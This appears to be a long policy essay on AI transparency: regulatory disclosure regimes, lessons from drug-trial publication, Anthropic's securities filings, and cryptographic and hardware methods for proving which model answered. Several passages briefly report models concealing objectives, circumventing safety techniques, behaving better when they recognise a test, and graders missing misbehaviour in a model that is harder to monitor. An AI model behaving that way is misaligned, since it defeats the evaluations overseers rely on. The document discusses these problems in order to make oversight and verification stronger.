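| Fact | To the EU's AI Office | To California's officials | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Design, number of parameters and main choices, on request | Nothing | Nothing |
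| Training compute | Notice that it passed 10²⁵ FLOP; the amount, on request | Nothing | At most, that the model is above a threshold |
| Data sources | Types, origins and selection methods, on request | Only what the public gets | One summary under each law |
| Safety tests | A full report on the model | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries, possibly redacted |
| Incidents | A report within 2 to 15 days | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

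An official in Brussels who asks for the documentation can check the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the compute against one another, using the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. No outsider could do this for GPT-4, because its technical report gave none of these figures. The full safety report should also describe the tests in enough detail for the AI Office to rerun some of them.

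The public summaries don't have to include the prompts, tools or number of attempts behind a score. A reader could therefore learn that a model had passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, but not how hard the testers had tried to draw that knowledge out.

### Federal reporting and the White House accord

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. The order did not require them to publish any of this. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

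Grok-3, probably the first model to pass that threshold, wasn't released until the following month. The duty also covered models that companies were still planning or training, so the government may have learned something from the reports. But the reports were confidential, and outsiders can't judge whether they were useful.

In August 2026 the White House reviewed a new framework for vetting advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

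Secret criteria are a more basic problem for Merton's universalism than secret evidence. When the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding standard or an easy one, or whether officials applied the same standard to two competitors.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or founders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of later making these steps law.

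The accord had no deadlines until early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies have now agreed to:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

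None of these commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or show them to the government, and none sets a deadline for finishing the audit. The audits can help companies find their own mistakes, but customers will learn only that an audit took place. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

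### The case for confidential disclosure

Supporters of confidential disclosure have a good security argument. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons risk might include the prompts that got past its safeguards. An official needs that account to judge the test, but someone planning an attack could also use it. The same is true of a company's description of how it monitors its AI agents, which a person or a model could use to avoid the monitoring.

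Confidential disclosure also lets regulators see information without exposing trade secrets to the public. Google withholds its training compute for fear of helping competitors, but the AI Office doesn't build rival models, and the AI Act requires it to protect the information it receives.

Companies may also be more candid in private. Anthropic's August risk report is good evidence of this, because the company admitted only in the private version that it might already have passed the factor of two. It might never have written that down if it had known the whole report would be published. But leaving the admission out of the public version misled readers.

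### Who checks the regulator

Confidential disclosure works only if officials have the time and expertise to understand what they receive. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In California, reports go to an emergency agency, which may be good at responding to incidents but has little reason to employ people who can find flaws in a safety test.

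Officials may also come under pressure from the companies or from other politicians. The US government's AI testing centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. If the centre approves a model, outsiders can't see the evidence, so they can't tell whether the staff reached that conclusion freely.

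Even an honest, expert regulator can make mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder to correct. If the AI Office accepts a weak safety report, the public sees only that the model stays on sale. An outside scientist who would have spotted the weakness can't read the report.

### What published drug trials revealed

Medicines regulation is a useful test of these arguments because it relied on confidential disclosure for decades and then added public disclosure. Drug companies had to give regulators the results of the trials behind an application, including the failed ones, while doctors mostly saw the trials that the companies chose to publish in journals.

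In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the regulatory and public records for 12 antidepressants, using US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews that covered 74 trials.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. In the journals, the drugs also looked about a third more effective than in the full set of trials, although each still did better than a placebo.

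The FDA had the unfavourable trials and, as far as Turner and colleagues could tell, had judged them correctly. Confidential disclosure therefore worked for the decision to approve the drugs, but it left doctors and patients without results they needed to choose between them. Similarly, a safety regulator for AI could make a sound decision about whether a model may be sold while hospitals and schools overestimate how well it works.

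Publication also helped outsiders warn about a drug's possible risks. After a legal settlement in 2004, GlaxoSmithKline put its trial results online. In 2007 two American researchers, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, combined 42 trials of the company's diabetes drug Avandia, many of them from that website, and calculated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The company had already given the FDA an analysis that also suggested a higher risk, but patients had not heard about it. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions three years later, after a new look at another trial. The outside analysis started a debate that the regulator needed to have, even if its estimate was too high.

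The antiviral drug Tamiflu had a similar history. Governments had spent billions stockpiling it, partly because they believed it kept people with influenza out of hospital. Researchers from the Cochrane network took years to get the full trial reports from the manufacturer and the European Medicines Agency. In 2014 they reported that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and that they had found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Other researchers analysed individual patients' records and disagreed, but by then both sides could base their arguments on evidence.

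Since 2016 the European Medicines Agency has published clinical reports itself, apart from a pause of several years after it moved from London to Amsterdam. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. In the first year it removed commercially confidential material from about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages. Anthropic decided for itself what to redact from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The comparison is rough, because drug companies had already patented many of their discoveries, but it suggests that a company left to decide for itself will redact far more than it needs to.

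The agency doesn't publish the details of how a company manufactures its drug. Test results can therefore be public while the production method stays secret, and drug companies have continued to develop new medicines under these rules.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Publishing a successful attack on a model's safeguards helps people repeat it, a risk that doesn't arise when a company publishes a drug's heart attack rate. Drug trials also follow a plan that the company fixes in advance and measure outcomes that doctors agree on, while AI developers often design their own tests. Some AI safety tests shouldn't be published in full, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of questions in an ordinary benchmark.

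### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would go well beyond disclosure. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

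David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies sometimes welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Anthropic already has in-house evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would most rivals.

A revenue threshold like California's would answer part of this objection by exempting small companies. It wouldn't help a company just above the threshold, or stop the largest companies from shaping the tests to suit their own models. Public rules and published results would make such influence easier to notice. The charge of capture also applies, at least in part, to the White House's framework, because officials reviewed it with the biggest companies and kept it from everyone else.

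A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as a manufacturer of safe cars might profit from crash tests, so Sacks's objection doesn't show that the proposals are wrong. The stronger reason for caution is that evaluators and officials would make many more judgments under Amodei's plan. Unless the law also required them to publish their evidence, the public would have to take those judgments on trust.

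### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic has made some of its most candid public statements because securities law required them. To sell shares to the public, an American company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if the filing contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact they needed to know. American courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

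Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, has about 90 pages on risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company told investors its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

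The filings are most informative about Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because the company had to keep them up to date while preparing to sell shares.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research has sped up, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
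| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, identifies the wording of 2 November as new to the filing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, though they look contradictory, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go. Someone who read only the system card would still have missed the more important news. Anthropic's safety policy and METR's assessment of 5 November may have contributed to the change, so securities law may not be the only cause.

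Investors also learned more about Anthropic's computing than readers of its technical documents did. The filing's first amendment disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $5 billion spent in one quarter on computing power bought at short notice. Anthropic had earned none of the points for compute on the 2025 transparency index. But the law protects people who buy shares, and they care about the company's total costs. Investors can't tell from the spending figures how much compute went into any one model.

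Filings can also be hard to learn from because companies list every danger they can think of to help protect themselves from lawsuits, and readers can't easily tell which ones worry the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), however, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the danger because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company.

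The SEC does not check whether the claims in a registration statement are true. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The filing gives Anthropic's conclusion that it has met its threshold but omits the supporting data. Investors can't test that conclusion themselves, but if it turns out to be false and they lose money, they can sue Anthropic and demand to see the evidence.

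## Proving facts about a model without revealing it

When METR or a regulator reads a developer's private files, the public has to trust its account of them. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. A developer can publish a short fingerprint of its secret model, called a commitment, and later prove a statement about that model to anyone with a computer. So far developers can prove only narrow statements about large models. The most useful of these is that a particular model produced a particular answer.

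### How a proof can hide what it is about

The simplest commitment uses a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single parameter in a model's file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. A developer that has published the string therefore can't later pass off another model as the original.

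Outsiders can check an ordinary hash only if they have the file. A zero-knowledge proof lets them verify that a statement about the file is true without learning anything else about it.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If someone claims that A × B = C, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

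A × (B × r) = C × r

Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices takes 125 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while this test takes 75 million. If the claimed product C is wrong anywhere, a random vector r will almost always reveal the error.

Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks, but the general procedure is similar:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to the intermediate results of the calculation.
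2. A hash of those commitments determines which random checks the provider must pass, so the provider can't prepare for them in advance.
3. The provider answers the checks, mixing in random numbers so that the answers don't give away the parameters.
4. Anyone can compare the answers with the published commitment.

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs only one message from the prover to the verifier.

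### One audit from start to finish

An outside evaluator has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proofs could connect the two like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The evaluator sends its test questions, and the developer returns each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.
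3. The evaluator checks the proofs, grades the answers and publishes the score beside the commitment.
4. The developer puts the model on sale, and customers get proofs that refer to the same commitment.

If the fingerprints match, customers are using the same model that received the score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed a similar arrangement, in which users can challenge a provider to show that its answers come from the weights with the certified score. The paper demonstrated this on small models.

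With such fingerprints, anyone could have seen that Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena from the one it released. Everyone has to check the same public fingerprint, though, because otherwise a dishonest provider could give one to the evaluator and another to its customers.

If the developer commits to a model before the evaluator writes its questions, those questions can't have been in the training data, so readers don't have to trust the developer's stated training cutoff.

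### Anthropic's FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a customer can't tell whether an answer came from the advertised model, a cheaper one that a routing service substituted, or an attacker who tampered with the text. Statistical identity tests can detect many substitutions by examining a large number of answers, but FlashProve can verify a single answer.

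Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 chip took about 221 seconds to prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, or about 111 tokens a second. A single request ran at 17 tokens a second. Each proof was about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds without the weights.

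Committing to the model took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Producing the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model normally.

That takes a lot of computation, but the method has improved quickly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied such proofs to the large model DeepSeek-V3 using ordinary processors, and called the work "computationally intensive". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only proof for Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's batch speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds, more than 5,000 times faster, although part of the difference may come from the hardware.

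A 200-question test would take about half an hour to prove on one H100 and would produce 3.8 GB of proofs, which an evaluator could easily manage. Fitting a modern test into the limit of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, would be harder. Epoch AI, for example, lets models use up to a million tokens on a single FrontierMath problem.

*Sable* (2026) reports proofs for longer sequences, of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, on one GPU. The 4,096-token proof took about 92 seconds once the software was ready. Even 16,384 tokens is too short for many reasoning tests.

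### What one FlashProve proof covers

A FlashProve proof ties the tokens in one request to one exact set of weights. The answer no longer comes from the committed weights if a provider stores the parameters less precisely to save money, or if a safeguard quietly sends the question to an older model.

But the proof doesn't cover everything in the product. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, would have the same weight fingerprint because only their safeguards differ. To connect a score to a product, a developer would also have to commit to the filters, the standing instructions and the amount of reasoning allowed.

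The number format causes another difficulty. Anthropic tested a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, and the proof uses whole-number arithmetic. Commercial services usually run models with floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that FlashProve therefore proves facts about a stand-in for the model that customers use. Rounding differences can build up over a long text, or change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. An honest provider might then be unable to prove a genuine answer, and the customer couldn't tell this from cheating.

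Song is promoting a rival design, but the objection is sound. A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to customers, though it would have to change its software to suit the proofs. Song's design instead checks the ordinary floating-point calculation and allows for some rounding. It also commits the provider to its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing tokens at random. Without a fixed rule, a provider that chose its own random numbers could keep generating answers until it got one it liked. Song admits that the new design doesn't fully prevent this either.

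To save work, Song's system checks a random sample of the calculation behind each answer. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation would require 2,073 checks per answer instead of 315, and proving would take about 6.6 times as much work. The default is enough to catch a provider that sends the whole request to a cheaper model, the kind of cheating Song considers most realistic.

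The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic wrote proofs of FlashProve's security in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The release includes a slow checking program written in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has no such formal backing. A bug there shouldn't make a careful checker accept a false answer, but it could leak information about the weights.

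FlashProve remains a research project. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

### Proving every answer or a random 1%

If answering a request costs 1 unit and proving the answer costs 72 more, a provider that proves everything spends 73 times as much as before. A provider that proves a random 1% of its answers spends an average of

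1 + 0.01 × 72 = 1.72 units per answer

At the heaviest load Anthropic tested, proving an answer took about 94 times as much compute as producing it, so proving 1% of requests would raise the average compute per request to 1.94 times that of answering alone. For a service that handled a million full-length requests a day with Maverick, proving all of them would occupy about 107 H100s around the clock, and proving 1% would occupy slightly more than one.

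Random checks work if the provider doesn't know which answers it will have to prove. FlashProve can make its proofs after the model has answered, so a customer or regulator could pick the answers afterwards. If the provider substitutes another model in a share s of its answers, n random checks catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n

| Share of answers from another model | 10 proofs | 100 proofs | 1,000 proofs |
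|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a checking rate of 1%, these columns correspond to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers. A large service that substituted a cheaper model often enough to save much money would soon get caught. A customer with only 1,000 answers would probably miss substitutions in 1% of them.

The formula also assumes that the checks cover all answers equally. If a provider gave the wrong model to one customer, who received 1,000 of its 100 million answers, 1,000 checks spread across the whole service would catch it only about 1% of the time. That customer would do better to demand proofs of its own answers. The rules must also count a missing proof as a failure, or a dishonest provider could decline to prove the answers it faked.

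### Chips that certify which program ran

Secure hardware can help outsiders check that a public service runs the same model that was tested, with less computation than a mathematical proof. A chip runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. An outsider who knows which hash to expect can check the signature and conclude that a genuine chip ran that program. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* distinguishes this from a mathematical proof, describing certified hardware as evidence that a calculation "happened inside a measured environment".

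In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) applied this to safety tests. The developer loads its secret model into the protected area, and the auditor loads its secret questions. The hardware runs the test and signs a record of which model, questions and code it used. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. The team built a prototype with Meta's Llama 3.1.

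With FlashProve, the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer, which could save them for training. A secure area would solve this problem, because neither side has to show its secrets to the other. The program can also include the filters and standing instructions, so the certificate could cover much more of the product.

In return, readers have to trust the manufacturer. According to Song, this means trusting its keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The provider has the most reason to cheat, and because it usually has physical control of the machines, it may also have the best opportunity to tamper with them.

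Song also objects that the method depends on particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs. But noze describes a secure platform that Google has built for TPUs, and says hardware certification is already in commercial use. Even so, when Google certifies its own model on its own chips, outsiders have to trust it as both the model's developer and the chips' maker.

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) look for another alternative to zero-knowledge proofs that requires less computation. They build on methods that keep a customer's prompt private from the provider. For now, secure hardware is more practical for long tests, while a zero-knowledge proof suits a reader who does not trust the chip maker.

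### Proofs about training data

Knowing which model produced an answer doesn't help anyone find out what it was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to convince a verifier that it trained a model on the data it says it used.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, the data in the order it was used, and the source of any random numbers, and commits to these records. A verifier can then start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the result is close to the saved one. The verifier repeats only some stretches, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training the model.

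Choi and colleagues test whether a developer trained on the documents it lists, using the fact that a model temporarily fits text it has just seen unusually well. If the developer lists a document in a certain stretch of training, the checkpoint right after that stretch should predict the document better than it predicts similar text from elsewhere. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed a document it never used. In their experiments, the method caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

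Proving facts about a model without revealing it could help settle some claims that outsiders can't check today. A verifier with the complete training data could search it for benchmark questions, or check whether Moonshot removed security material from the data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro.

But the verifier has to see the data and the checkpoints, so this isn't a zero-knowledge proof. The public would still have to trust the verifier unless the developer released everything. Small additions to the data are also hard to catch. If a developer hides test questions in one of 1,000 stretches of training and the verifier repeats ten at random, the verifier has a 1% chance of repeating the one with the questions. Even a few hidden questions could raise a score, as the experiments on Olmo 3 suggest.

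A zero-knowledge proof of an entire training run would keep the data secret too, but no one has made this practical for a frontier model. Current systems mostly cover running a model or making small adjustments to an existing one.

### Safety tests the public can replay

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed safety tests that the public can replay. Anyone can repeat a test only if the developer or evaluator publishes the questions, settings and grading rules, and the model stays available. Proofs would relax the last condition. Checking a saved answer and its FlashProve proof doesn't require the model, so anyone could do it even after the developer had withdrawn the model.

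People could then regrade old answers, knowing the answers were genuine. This would be valuable because graders disagree widely about which answers are harmful. A reader who thought a grader had mistaken a harmful story for a refusal could regrade the same answers using another definition of harm and publish a new rate of harmful answers.

Replay suits some safety tests much better than others. A developer risks little by publishing scenarios about blackmail in an imaginary company, but far more by publishing prompts that draw out instructions for making a virus. Published questions can also end up in the next model's training data. An evaluator could instead commit to its questions before the test, keep them secret until it ends, and then release them so that people could confirm it hadn't changed them after seeing the results. It would write new questions for the next model.

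### Valid proofs of a misleading result

A proof can establish which model ran, which question it received and what it answered. With a suitable program, it can also establish that the reported score follows from those answers. It can't establish that the test measured anything useful. If a grader counts harmful stories as evasions, the proof will still confirm that the program ran correctly, even though the resulting rate is wrong.

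A valid proof doesn't rule out selective reporting either. A developer could draw 20 random sets of 200 questions from a large pool, run its model on all of them and publish the best result with a proof for every answer. If the model's true score is 60%, the best of the 20 scores will typically be about 66%. Every proof will be valid, and readers won't know about the other 19 sets. An evaluator can prevent this for its own test if it chooses the questions after the developer has committed to the model, then publishes the score whatever it is. The developer can still run other tests in private and withhold the bad results.

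Proving that customers get the tested model doesn't prove that it will behave the same way for them as it did in testing. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to, even though its weights don't change.

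## Which disclosures would let outsiders check the claims

A developer can make most of its claims checkable without explaining how it built the model. It would have to keep a snapshot of the model available and publish the test questions or a random sample of them, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the transcripts, the grading instructions, the margins of error, and how many of the questions appeared in the training data. Checking these claims would not require the training data itself, the architecture, compute, training steps, or comparisons between versions that differ in one respect.

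Companies mostly defend secrecy about architecture, data and training methods, but they often disclose just as little about how they test their models. Most companies in the 2025 transparency index published capability scores without the code and prompts an outsider would need to reproduce them.

### The least a developer has to publish

| Claim | Least disclosure that lets others check it | Kind of detail |
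|---|---|---|
| "The model gets 86%" | Snapshot, test setup, a random sample of questions, and the model's answers | Test |
| "It beats the rival model" | The same for both models, question by question | Test |
| "Leaked questions didn't raise the score" | Overlap figures from a search that catches paraphrases, and scores on new questions | Test |
| "It gives fewer harmful answers" | Sample requests, full answers, the grader and its error rate | Test |
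| "It cannot do X" | Everything the testers tried, and for how long | Test |
| "Our safety training caused the improvement" | Results for a version without that training, and a list of what else differed | Recipe |
| "We can predict how the next model will do" | A forecast dated before training, the test text, and the smaller models' compute and loss | Both |

A sample of transcripts is often enough. If a grader misjudges 5% of the answers, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen answers has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one mistake. But the developer mustn't pick the sample. The developer could publish a hash of the full set of transcripts and then let someone else choose which ones it has to release.

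Some uses require a model's probabilities as well as its answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* gives the example of a doctor using a model for diagnosis, who would want to know how confident the model is. A percentage the model writes in its answer may not match the probability it assigns to that diagnosis.

If testers list everything they tried, others can judge how hard the testers looked for an ability and try something else, though the list can't prove that a model lacks that ability.

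To check claims about causes, outsiders need details of how the model was built, though not necessarily all of them. To find out whether a training method works in general, they need a description good enough to try it on an open model. Türkoğlu points to the report on OLMo 2, a fully open model. That report says where each architecture change came from and shows the effect of each in a figure. This is unusual. Of the 28 reports in Türkoğlu's sample that claimed something new, 11 properly tested at least one of their claims and four tested all of them.

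### A claim about GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders would like to check OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks.

To check this, a reader would start with the number of flags, which matters more than the number of tasks. A drop from 20 flags to 10 is less than twice its standard error and could be luck, while a drop from 200 to 100 is very unlikely to be luck.

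The reader would then need to know how well the grader works on each model, since Astra is also harder to monitor. Suppose both models misbehave in 200 tasks, and the grader catches 80% of the older model's cases but only 40% of Astra's. The flags would fall from 160 to 80 with no change in behaviour. This may not have happened, but readers can't rule it out from the published result.

OpenAI could show how much misbehaviour its grader misses without revealing anything about Astra's training. It could plant transcripts of known misbehaviour by each model among the ordinary ones and report what share the grader caught. People could instead read unflagged transcripts, but this would be slower. If they read 3,000 of Astra's and found nothing wrong, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.1%, or 54 cases in 54,000 tasks.

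OpenAI has a reason not to publish the tasks, because they came from its internal work. It could run the same comparison on public software projects and release those transcripts instead. Outsiders would need to know how Astra was trained only to check a further claim, that some change in training had made it behave better.

### A reporting standard for weapons tests

Under STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, developers would report many of these test details. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in.

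A developer that follows STREAM explains which threat a test represents, gives an example question, and describes how it graded the answers and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. It also reports the uncertainty in the scores, compares them with human scores, and says what result would have changed its conclusion. Knowing that result makes a safety claim much easier to dispute. For example, if a developer says that a score of 60% would have worried it, readers can ask whether a score of 58% should worry it too.

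A company could meet this standard without revealing its model's architecture, data or methods. Readers would know, for example, whether a test had 20 questions or 2,000. They still couldn't rerun a test whose questions are too dangerous to publish, and they would have to trust that the developer filled in the form honestly.

### DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*

Peer review lets a few outsiders ask for missing details before publication. In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and described it as the first major language model to undergo peer review. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and the journal published their reports with DeepSeek's replies.

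In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety. The paper says DeepSeek searched the training data for test questions and removed about six million texts from the mathematics data alone. DeepSeek acknowledged that the search would miss paraphrases. It also said that turning its base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

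DeepSeek denied in its replies to the reviewers that it had trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. The reviewers couldn't verify this because they didn't have the data. But DeepSeek had published its method, so other laboratories could try to replicate it. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s news team that these attempts suggested the method worked well without such copying, which gave outsiders indirect evidence about DeepSeek's claim.

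*Nature* had been less strict in May 2024, when it published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind to. The paper described the method in detail but included no working code. Scientists could use a website that limited the number of predictions per day and didn't accept most potential drugs. Roland Dunbrack, one of the reviewers, said he had asked for the code repeatedly and never received it.

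More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November 2024, for non-commercial use. It made the parameters available to academics on request. By then, several companies had built their own versions from the published description.

DeepMind had therefore disclosed enough for competitors to copy AlphaFold 3, but ordinary scientists couldn't test its accuracy on the molecules they cared about. OpenAI instead sold access to GPT-4 and withheld the details of how it was built. OpenAI's approach would have been more useful to a biologist who only wanted to know whether AlphaFold 3's predictions were right.

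### How close fully open models come

Fully open models let anyone check every kind of claim in the table, including claims about causes. The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool that finds word-for-word matches between Olmo's answers and its training data.

Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens and excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI training. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a quarter of the leaked estimate for GPT-4.

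The gap in compute between Apertus and some of the best closed models may be smaller than it looks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. That limit is about 16 times the compute used for Apertus.

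The gap in ability is much harder to close with compute alone, because leading companies also have better data and training methods. When the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it said the 32-billion-parameter version was narrowing the gap with open-weight models of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, which were not the best models even then.

### What the reasons for secrecy cover

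Developers and their defenders give four main reasons for withholding details, and each covers some details much better than others.

| Reason | Details it covers well | Details it hardly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Help to rivals | Data mixture, training steps, exact compute | Prompts, number of attempts, margins of error |
| Misuse | Dangerous questions, successful attacks, how filters work | Number of questions, grader's error rate |
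| Faster capability progress | New training methods | Test results, old recipes |
| Copyright claims | Names of sources, lists of books | Amount of data, overlap with tests |

Competition is a good reason to keep a new training method secret but a weaker reason to hide the architecture, at least for open-weight models, whose developers borrow heavily from one another. Türkoğlu found that 39 of the 48 architectures added to a widely used code library in 2025 had at least two of their three core parts taken from another model, although this partly reflects how the library's programmers write code. A rival also gains very little from learning that a developer gave its model three attempts at each test question.

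Secrecy between rivals can also harm safety. Cotra says companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies have told her they read rivals' system cards for ideas on monitoring and alignment training, but the cards usually lack the practical detail they need.

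The misuse argument for withholding details is strongest for those that would work as instructions, such as a successful attack prompt. It doesn't justify withholding the number of attack prompts tested or the share that succeeded. A developer can publish harmless prompts of the same type and let approved evaluators see the rest.

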